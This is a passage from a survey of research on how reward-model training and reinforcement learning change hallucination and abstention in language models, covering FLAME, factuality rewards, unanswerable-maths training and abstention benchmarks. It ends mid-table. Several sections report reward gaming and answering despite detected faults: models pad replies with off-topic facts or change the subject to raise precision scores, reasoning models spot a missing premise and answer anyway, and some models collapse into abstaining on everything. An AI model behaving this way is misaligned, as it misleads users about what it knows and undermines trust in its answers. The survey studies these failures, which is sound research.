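The content of the preference data matters too. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's preference data, some on helpfulness comparisons only, some on harmlessness comparisons only, and some on both. On a factuality test that involves picking the best of several replies, the harmlessness models were right 32.5% of the time, the helpfulness models 27.7% and the mixed models 27.2%.

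The factuality scores are too low to show much about whether training for helpfulness makes a reward model worse at recognising truth. Choosing at random among four replies would score 25%, and Tanwar and Atanasova call both single-objective results weak.

Their results show a much larger difference on LLMBar, a test that pairs a reply that follows the instruction with one that doesn't. In its adversarial versions, the bad reply is superficially attractive. The helpfulness models picked the right reply only 21% to 41% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so something about the bad replies was raising their scores. The harmlessness models picked the right reply 64% to 74% of the time.

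However, on two ordinary comparisons of helpfulness from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the harmlessness models picked the better reply only 16% to 18% of the time. A reward model could produce this pattern by giving low scores to replies that look detailed and cooperative, regardless of their truth or helpfulness. The harmlessness data may therefore have trained the models to penalize that style rather than to reward truth. The experiment also used only small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models and trained no assistant on the rewards. Harmlessness data also mostly teaches models to refuse unsafe requests rather than to abstain when they are unsure.

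### FLAME and the cost of detail

A preference for detail can increase hallucination even if it doesn't affect tone, because longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough early experiment on this, measured accuracy with FActScore, which automatically splits a reply into single claims and calculates the share that reference texts support.

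In a pilot, Llama-2 7B wrote short biographies, scoring 39.1% from memory and 55.4% with documents from a search system. Fine-tuning the model on the document-based biographies did not improve its score when it was tested without documents. It scored 35.7%, slightly worse than the 37.9% it scored after fine-tuning on biographies it had written from memory.

Preference training made the difference much larger. Training the model to prefer the document-based biographies over its own lowered the score to 23.5%, with 34.9 false claims per biography. Training it on pairs of its own biographies, with the winners and losers chosen using FActScore, raised the score to 41.6%.

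This probably happened because the documents contained facts the model had never learned. Training it to write such facts without the documents teaches it to make up specific claims, so more accurate training data can make a model less accurate.

The main experiment used Llama-2 70B and general requests. The standard version had two stages:

1. Fine-tuning on 3,200 requests with replies written by people.
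2. DPO on pairs of the model's own replies, with the fine-tuned model itself judging which one followed the instruction better.

FLAME changes both stages, but only for requests that call for facts. In fine-tuning, it replaces the human replies to these requests with replies that the pretrained model generated after being shown a few examples, so the training text contains little information that the model didn't learn in pretraining. It keeps the human replies to other requests, such as requests for stories. In DPO, it adds a second set of preference pairs. A separate factuality reward checks the claims in several replies to the same request against retrieved documents, and the replies with the highest and lowest shares of correct claims form a pair. The researchers discard a pair if the two replies differ by more than half a point on the five-point instruction-following score, so that training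 doesn't favor replies that are more factual only because they are less helpful.

The table shows the average number of claims per biography for 183 people and the win rate on AlpacaEval. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 model compares each reply with one from the standard two-stage model.

| Llama-2 70B | True claims | False claims | FActScore | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | – |
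| Standard fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning, factuality pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| FLAME fine-tuning | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% | 29.1% |
| FLAME fine-tuning and DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Standard fine-tuning doubled the number of false claims, and standard DPO then added a net 8.2 false claims and 3.5 true ones per biography, so only about 30% of the extra claims were true. If a false claim does $L$ times as much harm as a true one does good, DPO's additions are a net benefit only when $L$ is below $3.5/8.2$, or about 0.43. Yet the win rate on general requests rose from 27.1% to 50.0%, which shows how little the judge's verdicts there reflect this kind of error. Replies also got longer, by 22% on biographies and 64% on AlpacaEval.

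Biographies were the worst case. On two sets of general factual questions, standard DPO also added false claims, but it added more true ones. The average FActScore rose by 3 points on one set and fell by 1.5 on the other. In these tests, rewarding instruction-following reliably increased the number of false claims but did not always lower the share of claims that were true.

Training on factuality pairs alone reduced false claims but made the model less helpful, with a win rate of 40.8%. FLAME avoided most of this trade-off. Compared with standard training, it gave slightly more true claims and 6.5 fewer false ones per biography at about the same win rate, so it does better however heavily errors are penalized. For Marianne McAndrew, an actress the model probably knew little about, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. Leaving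 out doubtful details resembles abstention but still gives the user some information.

FLAME did not fully prevent assistant training from reducing factual accuracy. Its biographies still contained more than twice as many false claims as the pretrained model's, though the examples in that model's prompt may have kept its biographies short. With a penalty of one point per false claim, the pretrained model scores 1.8 and FLAME scores −2.6.

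The instruction-following judgements in DPO also came from a model, so the experiment doesn't directly show what human raters would have rewarded. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained on its own proprietary data, gives some indication. It beat the standard model on AlpacaEval 66.2% of the time and made 43.6 false claims per biography, more than any other model in the table, but it also differed from the standard model in many other ways.

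### Nine claims out of ten, or eighteen out of twenty-four

Rewarding factual precision, the share of claims that are true, can favour short replies over longer ones that contain more correct information. Suppose a short reply to a question makes 10 claims, of which 9 are true, and a long reply makes 24, of which 18 are true. Precision is 90% for the short reply and 75% for the long one, so the reward favours the short reply, although the long one contains twice as many true claims.

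With a penalty of $L$ per false claim, the short reply scores $9 - L$ and the long one $18 - 6L$, so the long reply is better when $L < 1.8$. This is the abstention threshold again, applied to the 14 additional claims, of which 9 (64%) are true. At $L = 1.8$, the threshold is $1.8/2.8$, also 64%. Scoring by precision alone ignores this trade-off, since a reply with a single safe claim would score 100% and beat both.

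*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often avoided errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. The researchers added a reward for replies that a judge model rated as more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy, but this added few claims. They suspect that the judge kept preferring the new, shorter replies because the old ones contained so many hallucinations.

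A model can also raise its precision by changing the subject. In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A fact-checker would rate this reply highly, even though most of it does not answer the question.

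### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on FLAME, designed a reward to block both shortcuts. A reply in the wrong format gets −1. Any other reply with $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, gets

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B.$$

- The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This also makes very short replies less attractive, since one true claim out of one earns only 0.5.
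- The second term rewards detail. The logarithm makes each additional true claim worth less than the one before.
- In the third term, $B$ is 1 if a judge model considers the reply better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. It is there to keep replies relevant and useful.

With $\lambda = 0$, the short reply in the example has a reward of $9/11 = 0.818$ and the long one $18/25 = 0.720$. If $\mu = 0.1$ and only the long reply beats the reference, its reward rises to 0.820, slightly above the short reply's. The detail term is weaker than it looks, because without the judge $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 0.15 (using natural logarithms) for the long reply to have the higher reward.

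The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate replies, then trained it by reinforcement learning with this reward. They counted claims with VeriScore, which checks each one against Google search results. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. For the win rate, GPT-4o judged replies against the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
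|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone cut the model's total claims from about 46 to 40, but more of them were true, so its replies did not lose substance. They did become less relevant, and adding a reward for detail made this worse. The model trained on both precision and detail had the best precision in the table but the lowest win rate, and the researchers found that it padded its replies with general facts that had little to do with the question.

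Adding the judge term fixed this and lowered precision by less than two points. The paper's main model was trained with the precision and judge terms and with $\lambda$ set to 0, so it received no direct reward for detail. It makes 5.5 more true claims and 11.3 fewer false ones per reply than the original model. Its win rate ranged from 47.1% to 65.2% across the six sets of questions, so it was below 50% on at least one set.

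DPO on the same kind of data reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. The researchers had matched the lengths of the winning and losing replies so that the model wouldn't just learn to write less. Unlike their main method, this DPO run did not include the judge term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm.

All of these figures come from automatic judges, with no human validation. The researchers also used versions of VeriScore both to train the model and to test it, so the model may have learned some of VeriScore's quirks. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat the work in which 400 steps of training raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general factual requests, roughly a tenth of the published gains, while detail fell. This attempt used less training than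 the original, so it doesn't refute the result, but the gains evidently require a lot of training.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) examines training in which a grader checks a reply against a list of desired points and rewards coverage, the share of those points the reply includes. Rewarding coverage alone fails in the other direction, because a reply can score well while containing a lot of wrong or unnecessary material. The paper proposes rewarding a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and precision, which stays low if either is low. Suppose the list has 20 points and the two replies in the example cover 9 and 18 of them. With equal weights, the short reply scores 0.60 and the long one 0.82. To use this reward, someone has to decide in advance what a complete answer contains, which is feasible for a set of training questions but not for everything users ask.

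### Do people want to hear about uncertainty?

All these rewards use a judge as a stand-in for users. If users prefer assistants that admit uncertainty, better raters might remove much of the conflict. If users don't, even accurate preference data will train models to sound sure.

Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to hedges in AI replies. In one experiment, 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities, each with the beginning of an AI system's reply, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on emphatic replies nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones about as often, but when a reply expressed doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

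Other participants played 50 rounds with feedback. When the hedges matched the system's errors, they made the right decision 97% of the time. The researchers also tested versions with five misleading replies in the first 20 rounds. When those replies were confident errors, participants averaged 76% right decisions in the misleading rounds and 86% in the accurate ones. When they were correct answers with needless hedges, the averages were 66% and 98%, so excess confidence did more lasting damage than excess doubt. The experiment measured how well people used hedges, but raters in preference training record which answers they like.

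*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that hedging can make people think less of an AI system. In the experiment, 210 participants judged a system's placements in a shared task. They rated its apparent confidence at 58.5 out of 100 when it hedged its descriptions and 85.7 when it did not. They also thought it less likely to be correct when it hedged (56.1 against 67.3) and rated it lower for understanding its partner (3.24 out of 5 against 3.60). A rater who rewards apparent understanding would therefore penalise the hedged version.

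Evidence from outside AI is also inconclusive. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a study of what users want from personal assistants, cites a 2023 experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which disclosing uncertainty in science news had no overall effect. The experiment also introduced a scale for how much people like to hear about uncertainty, and opposite effects on readers who like it and readers who don't could have cancelled out.

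People may also change their minds when they are penalised for errors. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave participants questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Participants with access answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but were almost twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, participants sought and followed the advice less and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Most raters in preference training are not penalised for choosing a fluent but false answer.

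None of these studies had people use both an assistant that admits uncertainty and one that doesn't, and then choose between them. Such a test would also have to separate useful hedges from routine ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) shows one way to present that distinction to raters. Its instructions define helpful uncertainty wording as wording that helps users decide how much to rely on the information, and specify that it should be woven into the answer rather than added at the beginning or end.

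## Loss of abstention after training on maths problems

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks only the final answer, so a confident tone does not increase the reward. But when a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, abstaining gets the same reward as a wrong answer. The training problems also normally all have solutions, so the model never sees a question on which it should abstain.

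### Why abstaining never gains ground

Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely when it scores above the model's average for that problem, and less likely when it scores below. Suppose a model tries a hard problem eight times, answering correctly once, answering wrongly four times and saying "I don't know" three times. If a correct reply scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 1/8. The correct reply is 7/8 above the average and the other seven are each 1/8 below it, so training discourages each abstention as much as each wrong answer.

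More generally, let $a$ be the probability that the model abstains on a problem and $p$ the probability that it is right when it answers. Its average reward is $(1-a)p$. Relative to that average, the two kinds of reply earn

$$\text{answering: } p-(1-a)p = ap, \qquad \text{abstaining: } 0-(1-a)p = -(1-a)p.$$

Answering earns $p$ more reward on average than abstaining. If $p$ is zero, every reply earns nothing and the model doesn't change. So each problem in the set can only lower the rate of abstention or leave it unchanged.

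Most of this pressure to answer is harmless in itself, because it is strongest on problems the model can usually solve, where abstaining would be a mistake. It becomes harmful if the habit of always answering carries over to questions with no answer. A developer can give "I don't know" its own reward, as *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) did on grade-school maths, but the model still won't see faulty questions unless the training set contains some.

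### Competition problems with a piece missing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much training on maths problems reduces abstention, and whether adding faulty problems restores it. They trained two open models without instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two with it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions.

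Shi and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o3-mini to alter the problems so that they became faulty. It could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. It could also decline if there was no plausible alteration. They call the altered problems Synthetic Unanswerable Math, or SUM.

In one of the problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The numbers are 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. The altered version leaves out that the numbers start with 1. Three more sets then fit (10 to 61 with 40 erased, 18 to 52 with 21 erased, and 27 to 44 with 37 erased), so there is no single answer. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered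 37.

All the training runs used the PPO algorithm for 200 steps, with the same reward. The model earned 1 for a correct answer to a sound problem or for "I don't know" in the answer box on a faulty one, and 0 for anything else. The standard run had no faulty problems, so "I don't know" always earned 0. Every prompt, in training and in testing, included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

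### Abstention before and after

The researchers tested abstention on three sets of unanswerable questions: 246 human-checked SUM problems, 600 human-labelled maths word problems from UMWP, and 1,032 questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. After standard training, all four models abstained less often on all three sets. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on UMWP fell from 30% to 8%.

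Shi and colleagues report that standard training reduced abstention by more than 80% relative to its starting rate in some cases. All four models were already answering most unanswerable questions at the beginning of training, when their abstention rates, averaged over the three sets, were between 0 and 20%.

Two features of the set-up could also affect how far abstention fell. Only "I don't know" in the answer box counts as abstaining, so a reply that explains in other words why the problem has no solution is scored as a failure to abstain. In the standard run, every training prompt offered "I don't know" as an option but no problem rewarded it, so the models learned to ignore it. Ordinary maths training doesn't usually offer that option. If a model rarely abstains during training, the algorithm has few abstentions to discourage, so the loss there could be smaller.

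### One faulty problem in ten

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with faulty ones. The table compares the results with those from standard training. The last column shows the average change in accuracy across five sets of answerable maths problems, calculated from the published scores.

| | SUM | UMWP | SelfAware | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | −2.8 points |
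| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | −3.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | −2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | −2.2 points |

The three larger models abstained much more often and lost little accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's loss in accuracy ranged from 0 points on MATH-500 to 7 points on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems that each model attempted eight times.

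It is not clear how much of that loss comes from over-abstention. The largest drop on any set, 10 points on AMC23, was in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had hardly learned to abstain. That drop amounts to four problems, so differences between training runs could account for much of it. Shi and colleagues do not report how often the models abstained on the answerable problems, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

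The small model did learn to abstain when the share of faulty problems rose to 30%, reaching about 90% abstention on average. The two instruction-tuned models learned fastest, often within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. One plausible reason for the delay is that a reward can only strengthen replies the model sometimes gives. If a model almost never writes "I don't know" on a faulty maths problem, it is almost never rewarded for doing so.

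Larger shares of faulty problems reduced accuracy more. When half of the problems were faulty, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from about 36% to 25% for Llama, although it stayed between 50% and 53% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When only 1% were faulty, abstention increased little or not at all.

The reward itself suggests why accuracy suffers. Suppose a model thinks a problem is faulty with probability $u$ and, if it is sound, expects to solve it with probability $p$. Answering earns $(1-u)p$ on average and abstaining earns $u$, so abstaining is better when

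$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

On an easy problem with $p = 0.9$, the model should abstain only if its estimated chance of a fault is above 47%. On a very hard one with $p = 0.1$, a 9% chance is enough. Since 10% of the training problems are faulty, a model that cannot tell faulty problems from sound ones does best by abstaining on the hardest problems, even though it loses the few it would have solved. If half of the problems were faulty, such a model would do best by abstaining on every problem it isn't certain to solve.

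Conversely, if a model assigns zero probability to a problem being unsound ($u = 0$), its expected reward for abstaining is zero, even if it has only a 1% chance of solving the problem. The reward therefore encourages models to detect faulty questions, but not to abstain when a sound question is too hard for them.

Training with SUM also doesn't check the model's reasons for abstaining. On the blackboard problem, the trained model correctly replied "I don't know", but it reasoned that infinitely many combinations would fit, when only four do. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) address this in *Abstain-R1* by also rewarding a clarification that correctly identifies what is missing. They report that a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way became competitive with much larger systems on unanswerable queries and stayed strong on answerable ones. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewards asking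 about the missing premise most, then giving an answer that depends on a stated condition, then abstaining.

### The result on factual questions

As the table shows, the model abstained on 99% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, even though it had not been trained on any unanswerable questions outside maths. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge rather than learning surface-level rules.

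The result doesn't establish that, because a model that said "I don't know" to everything except maths would score 100%. Ruling this out requires answerable factual questions, and the study has none. All five answerable sets contain maths problems, with some physics, and the appendix contains only the prompts and training settings. SelfAware includes questions with known answers, but the study used only the unanswerable ones.

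The model may abstain too often outside maths. Nine out of ten maths training problems were answerable, so training penalised needless abstention in that subject, but nothing in the training did the same for history or geography. The model scored 85% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, which shows that it did not abstain on everything in maths but not whether it over-abstained in other subjects.

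Errors in the training data also push in this direction. Two of the researchers reviewed samples of the problems o3-mini had altered and judged 86.93% validly unanswerable, with only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). About 13% of the supposedly unanswerable problems, or 1.3% of the whole training set, were therefore probably still answerable or otherwise badly made, yet training rewarded "I don't know" on them.

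Even taken at face value, the SelfAware result shows transfer only from one kind of faulty question to another. The test asks questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, so it doesn't show whether a model would admit that it can't recall an obscure birthday. The prompt also kept the sentence that offers "I don't know" as an answer, which most users don't include. A stronger test would mix answerable and unanswerable factual questions and leave that sentence out.

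### AbstentionBench and two reasoning models

*AbstentionBench*, a broader comparison by researchers at Meta, combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out a fault in the question, which is a much looser test than looking for a fixed phrase. A Llama 3.1 8B model judges the replies. On a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 88% of the time and caught 83% of the abstentions.

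AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, each with the ordinary assistant it was made from. Average abstention recall was 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and 43% for s1.1 32B, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The average fall was 24 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as 24%. Relative to the original assistants' recall, the falls were 30% and 39%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points.

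Abstention also fell in maths and science, the subjects in which the reasoning models had trained. One question asked how fast the top of a ladder would be sliding when it was 3 metres above the ground, without giving the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. The reasoning s1.1 produced mentioned several times that the length was missing. The model tried lengths of 5 and then 6 metres, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and answered 6√2 metres per second.

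Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word-pieces) increased its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's model behaved similarly on two of the sets. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern. Its recall on science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and its recall on two maths sets hardly changed.

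The method may have exaggerated s1.1's loss of abstention. To get its answer, the researchers ended its reasoning and added "Final Answer:", which seems likely to encourage a definite answer. A system prompt telling the models not to guess raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so some of the loss can be reversed without any training.

Both reasoning models learned by supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, so the 24-point fall doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning, although people often cite it that way. DeepSeek's examples came from a larger model that had been through reinforcement learning. If the examples nearly always ended in an answer, imitating them would discourage abstention, whatever reward was used to train the model that wrote them.

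### The stages of Tülu 3

Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning requires comparing the same model immediately before and after that training. Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows this comparison because the institute released a copy after each stage of training. *AbstentionBench* gives these averages.

| | 8B recall | 8B accuracy | 70B recall | 70B accuracy |
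|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered abstention recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. The drop in both models fits the theory, but it is tiny compared with the 24 points. The test is also weak, because this stage barely changed accuracy either. A longer or more intensive run might lower abstention recall more.

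DPO raised recall by 10 points at both sizes, which is evidence against a simple claim that preference training suppresses abstention. The training data may partly explain the increase, because it included examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not comply with, and AbstentionBench uses test questions from the same collection. Supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced recall on questions with missing context, even though the 8B model's overall average barely changed. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions.

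*Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested factual writing at the released stages of OLMo 3 Instruct 7B, a newer model also from the Allen Institute. DPO increased both the number of supported claims and the number of refusals, and the later stage with verifiable rewards further improved the share of claims that were supported. This is compatible with the Tülu result, which measured whether a model notices a faulty question, not whether it writes accurately about real subjects. But it shows that training with verifiable rewards need not make a model less factual overall.

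### Noticing the fault and answering anyway

The ladder problem raises the possibility that reasoning models can still detect faults but no longer act on them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five reasoning models using problems from SUM. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Abstention ranged from 17% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B, the only model above 50%.

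In some failures, the model made up an answer. In others, it repeated its reasoning until it reached its 10,000-token limit, often after writing that information was missing. The researchers interrupted these repetitive attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases, the model correctly abstained at one of those points. The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes distinguished faulty problems from sound ones with over 80% accuracy.

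The probe results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Liu and colleagues found better evidence by monitoring the models while they reasoned and intervening to encourage abstention when a fault seemed likely. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate on SUM rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. If the model had lost the ability to recognise faults, prompting it at the right moment could not have restored so much abstention without also causing more needless abstentions. Developers should therefore find it easier to restore the habit of abstaining than they would to teach the skill of recognising faults. The retained ability may also explain why SUM training worked so quickly on the instruction-tuned models.

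### Newer reasoning models

The pattern has held up in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1, Falcon-H1 and Phi-4-mini, on questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench. QuestBench removes one number from school maths problems. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining on average, and in four of the six pairs.

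The researchers conclude that reasoning training caused the difference. That is probably partly right, but a released reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart can differ in their data and in every later stage of training. Unlike the Tülu copies, the six pairs therefore can't show which stage was responsible.

They also gave some of the questions to people. The 83 participants in the final analysis recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. All the reasoning models did worse than the participants. The models tended to write at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although they had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because they saw examples first and then chose between two buttons, one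 labelled "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to decide to abstain in free text.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four reasoning models with a reward for correct outcomes and a penalty for continuing to reason after they had settled whether information was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and all came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the results are only weak evidence about whether the gains would transfer to other benchmarks.

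Other recent studies test the effect of reasoning in a finished model rather than the effect of training. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models images with instructions for a robot, some of which the robot could not or should not carry out as given. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measured how often models correctly abstain, and switching thinking on lowered that rate by 14 points when the models had no search results to draw on. In psychiatry, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found no steady trend. When cases contained too little information, Gemini 2.5 Flash made a premature diagnosis in 24.2% of them without reasoning, 18.9% with a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, and 23.2% with 2,048 tokens. The model also declined to diagnose in about 71% of the cases where it did have enough information, so more abstention would not have been an improvement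 there.

### Rewarding the false steps along with the answer

Checking only the final answer can also reinforce false statements when developers apply the same method to factual questions. A reasoning model may write several false statements before reaching a correct answer, and the reward then strengthens the whole text. Trying a wrong approach and dropping it can be useful in maths, but writing that Mount Everest is in Arizona and then retracting it does not help the model answer a question about the mountain.

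Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked such statements in six Qwen and Olmo models trained on TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, and on QuALITY, which contains questions about long texts. About 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim. Atmakuru and Goyal turned false claims from successful attempts into four-option multiple-choice questions, with the false claim as the "right" answer, and tested copies of the models saved throughout training.

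After the reward, the models chose the false claim 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false claims they had produced on questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points, so a general shift during training cannot explain the larger increase. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions, where correct attempts were rare. Retracting a claim made almost no difference to how well the model retained it.

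The models also became less likely to abstain when asked about the false claims, by 7.23% on average. In the maths experiments, training removes abstention because abstaining is never rewarded, but here the model also learns a false answer. It is unclear how much harm this does in practice, because choosing a false option from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. However, Atmakuru and Goyal found that the models assigned the false statements a higher probability as free text after the reward, which suggests that the effect isn't confined to multiple choice.

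## Reinforcement learning that rewards "I don't know"

When a correct answer earns 1 and every other reply earns 0, a model gains nothing by abstaining. An obvious fix is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-L$ for a wrong answer. This uses the scoring rule behind the abstention threshold, $L/(1+L)$, as a training reward. Some models trained this way learn to abstain selectively, but others abstain on everything.

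### Scoring replies against their group

The experiments in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, and the algorithm gives reply $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training then favours the replies with a positive advantage.

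Suppose $L = 1$ and a group of four contains one correct answer, two wrong answers and one abstention. The rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.25, so the abstention is slightly above average. In a second group, with three wrong answers and one abstention, the mean is −0.75 and the abstention has the highest reward. The table gives the advantages for both groups and those from a binary reward, which treats an abstention the same as an error.

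| | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, three-valued reward | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| First group, binary reward | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Second group, three-valued reward | – | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Second group, binary reward | – | 0 | 0 |

With $L = 1$, an abstention earns more than the group's average reward whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. Training therefore pushes a model that is usually wrong early on towards abstaining on most questions, including some it could have learned to answer. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning from that question.

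A smaller penalty makes no difference in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The abstention in the second group has an advantage of 1.73 whether $L$ is 0.1 or 10.

### Two experiments with the same reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with $L = 1$ on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The models reasoned step by step before answering, either from memory or with up to 50 web pages per question. With the web pages, Llama's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0%. A binary reward gave higher accuracy (60.3%), but 39.5% of the answers were wrong and the model almost never abstained.

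The model tended to abstain when it would otherwise have been wrong. On hard questions that almost no training method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same two models and the same reward but got a much worse result. They trained on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, and had the models answer from memory in at most 64 tokens, without written reasoning. Accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes (the amount of data per update) they tried. At the smallest, 64, the Llama model soon abstained on every question. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". They sampled a group of eight replies per question, and most of the groups that affect abstention contained only wrong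 answers and abstentions, like the second group above.

However, the three-valued models in their main results did not collapse completely. The table compares them with the TruthRL models before and after training. The figures are percentages of test questions from the dataset used for training.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG with web pages | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 7.7 → 24.0 |
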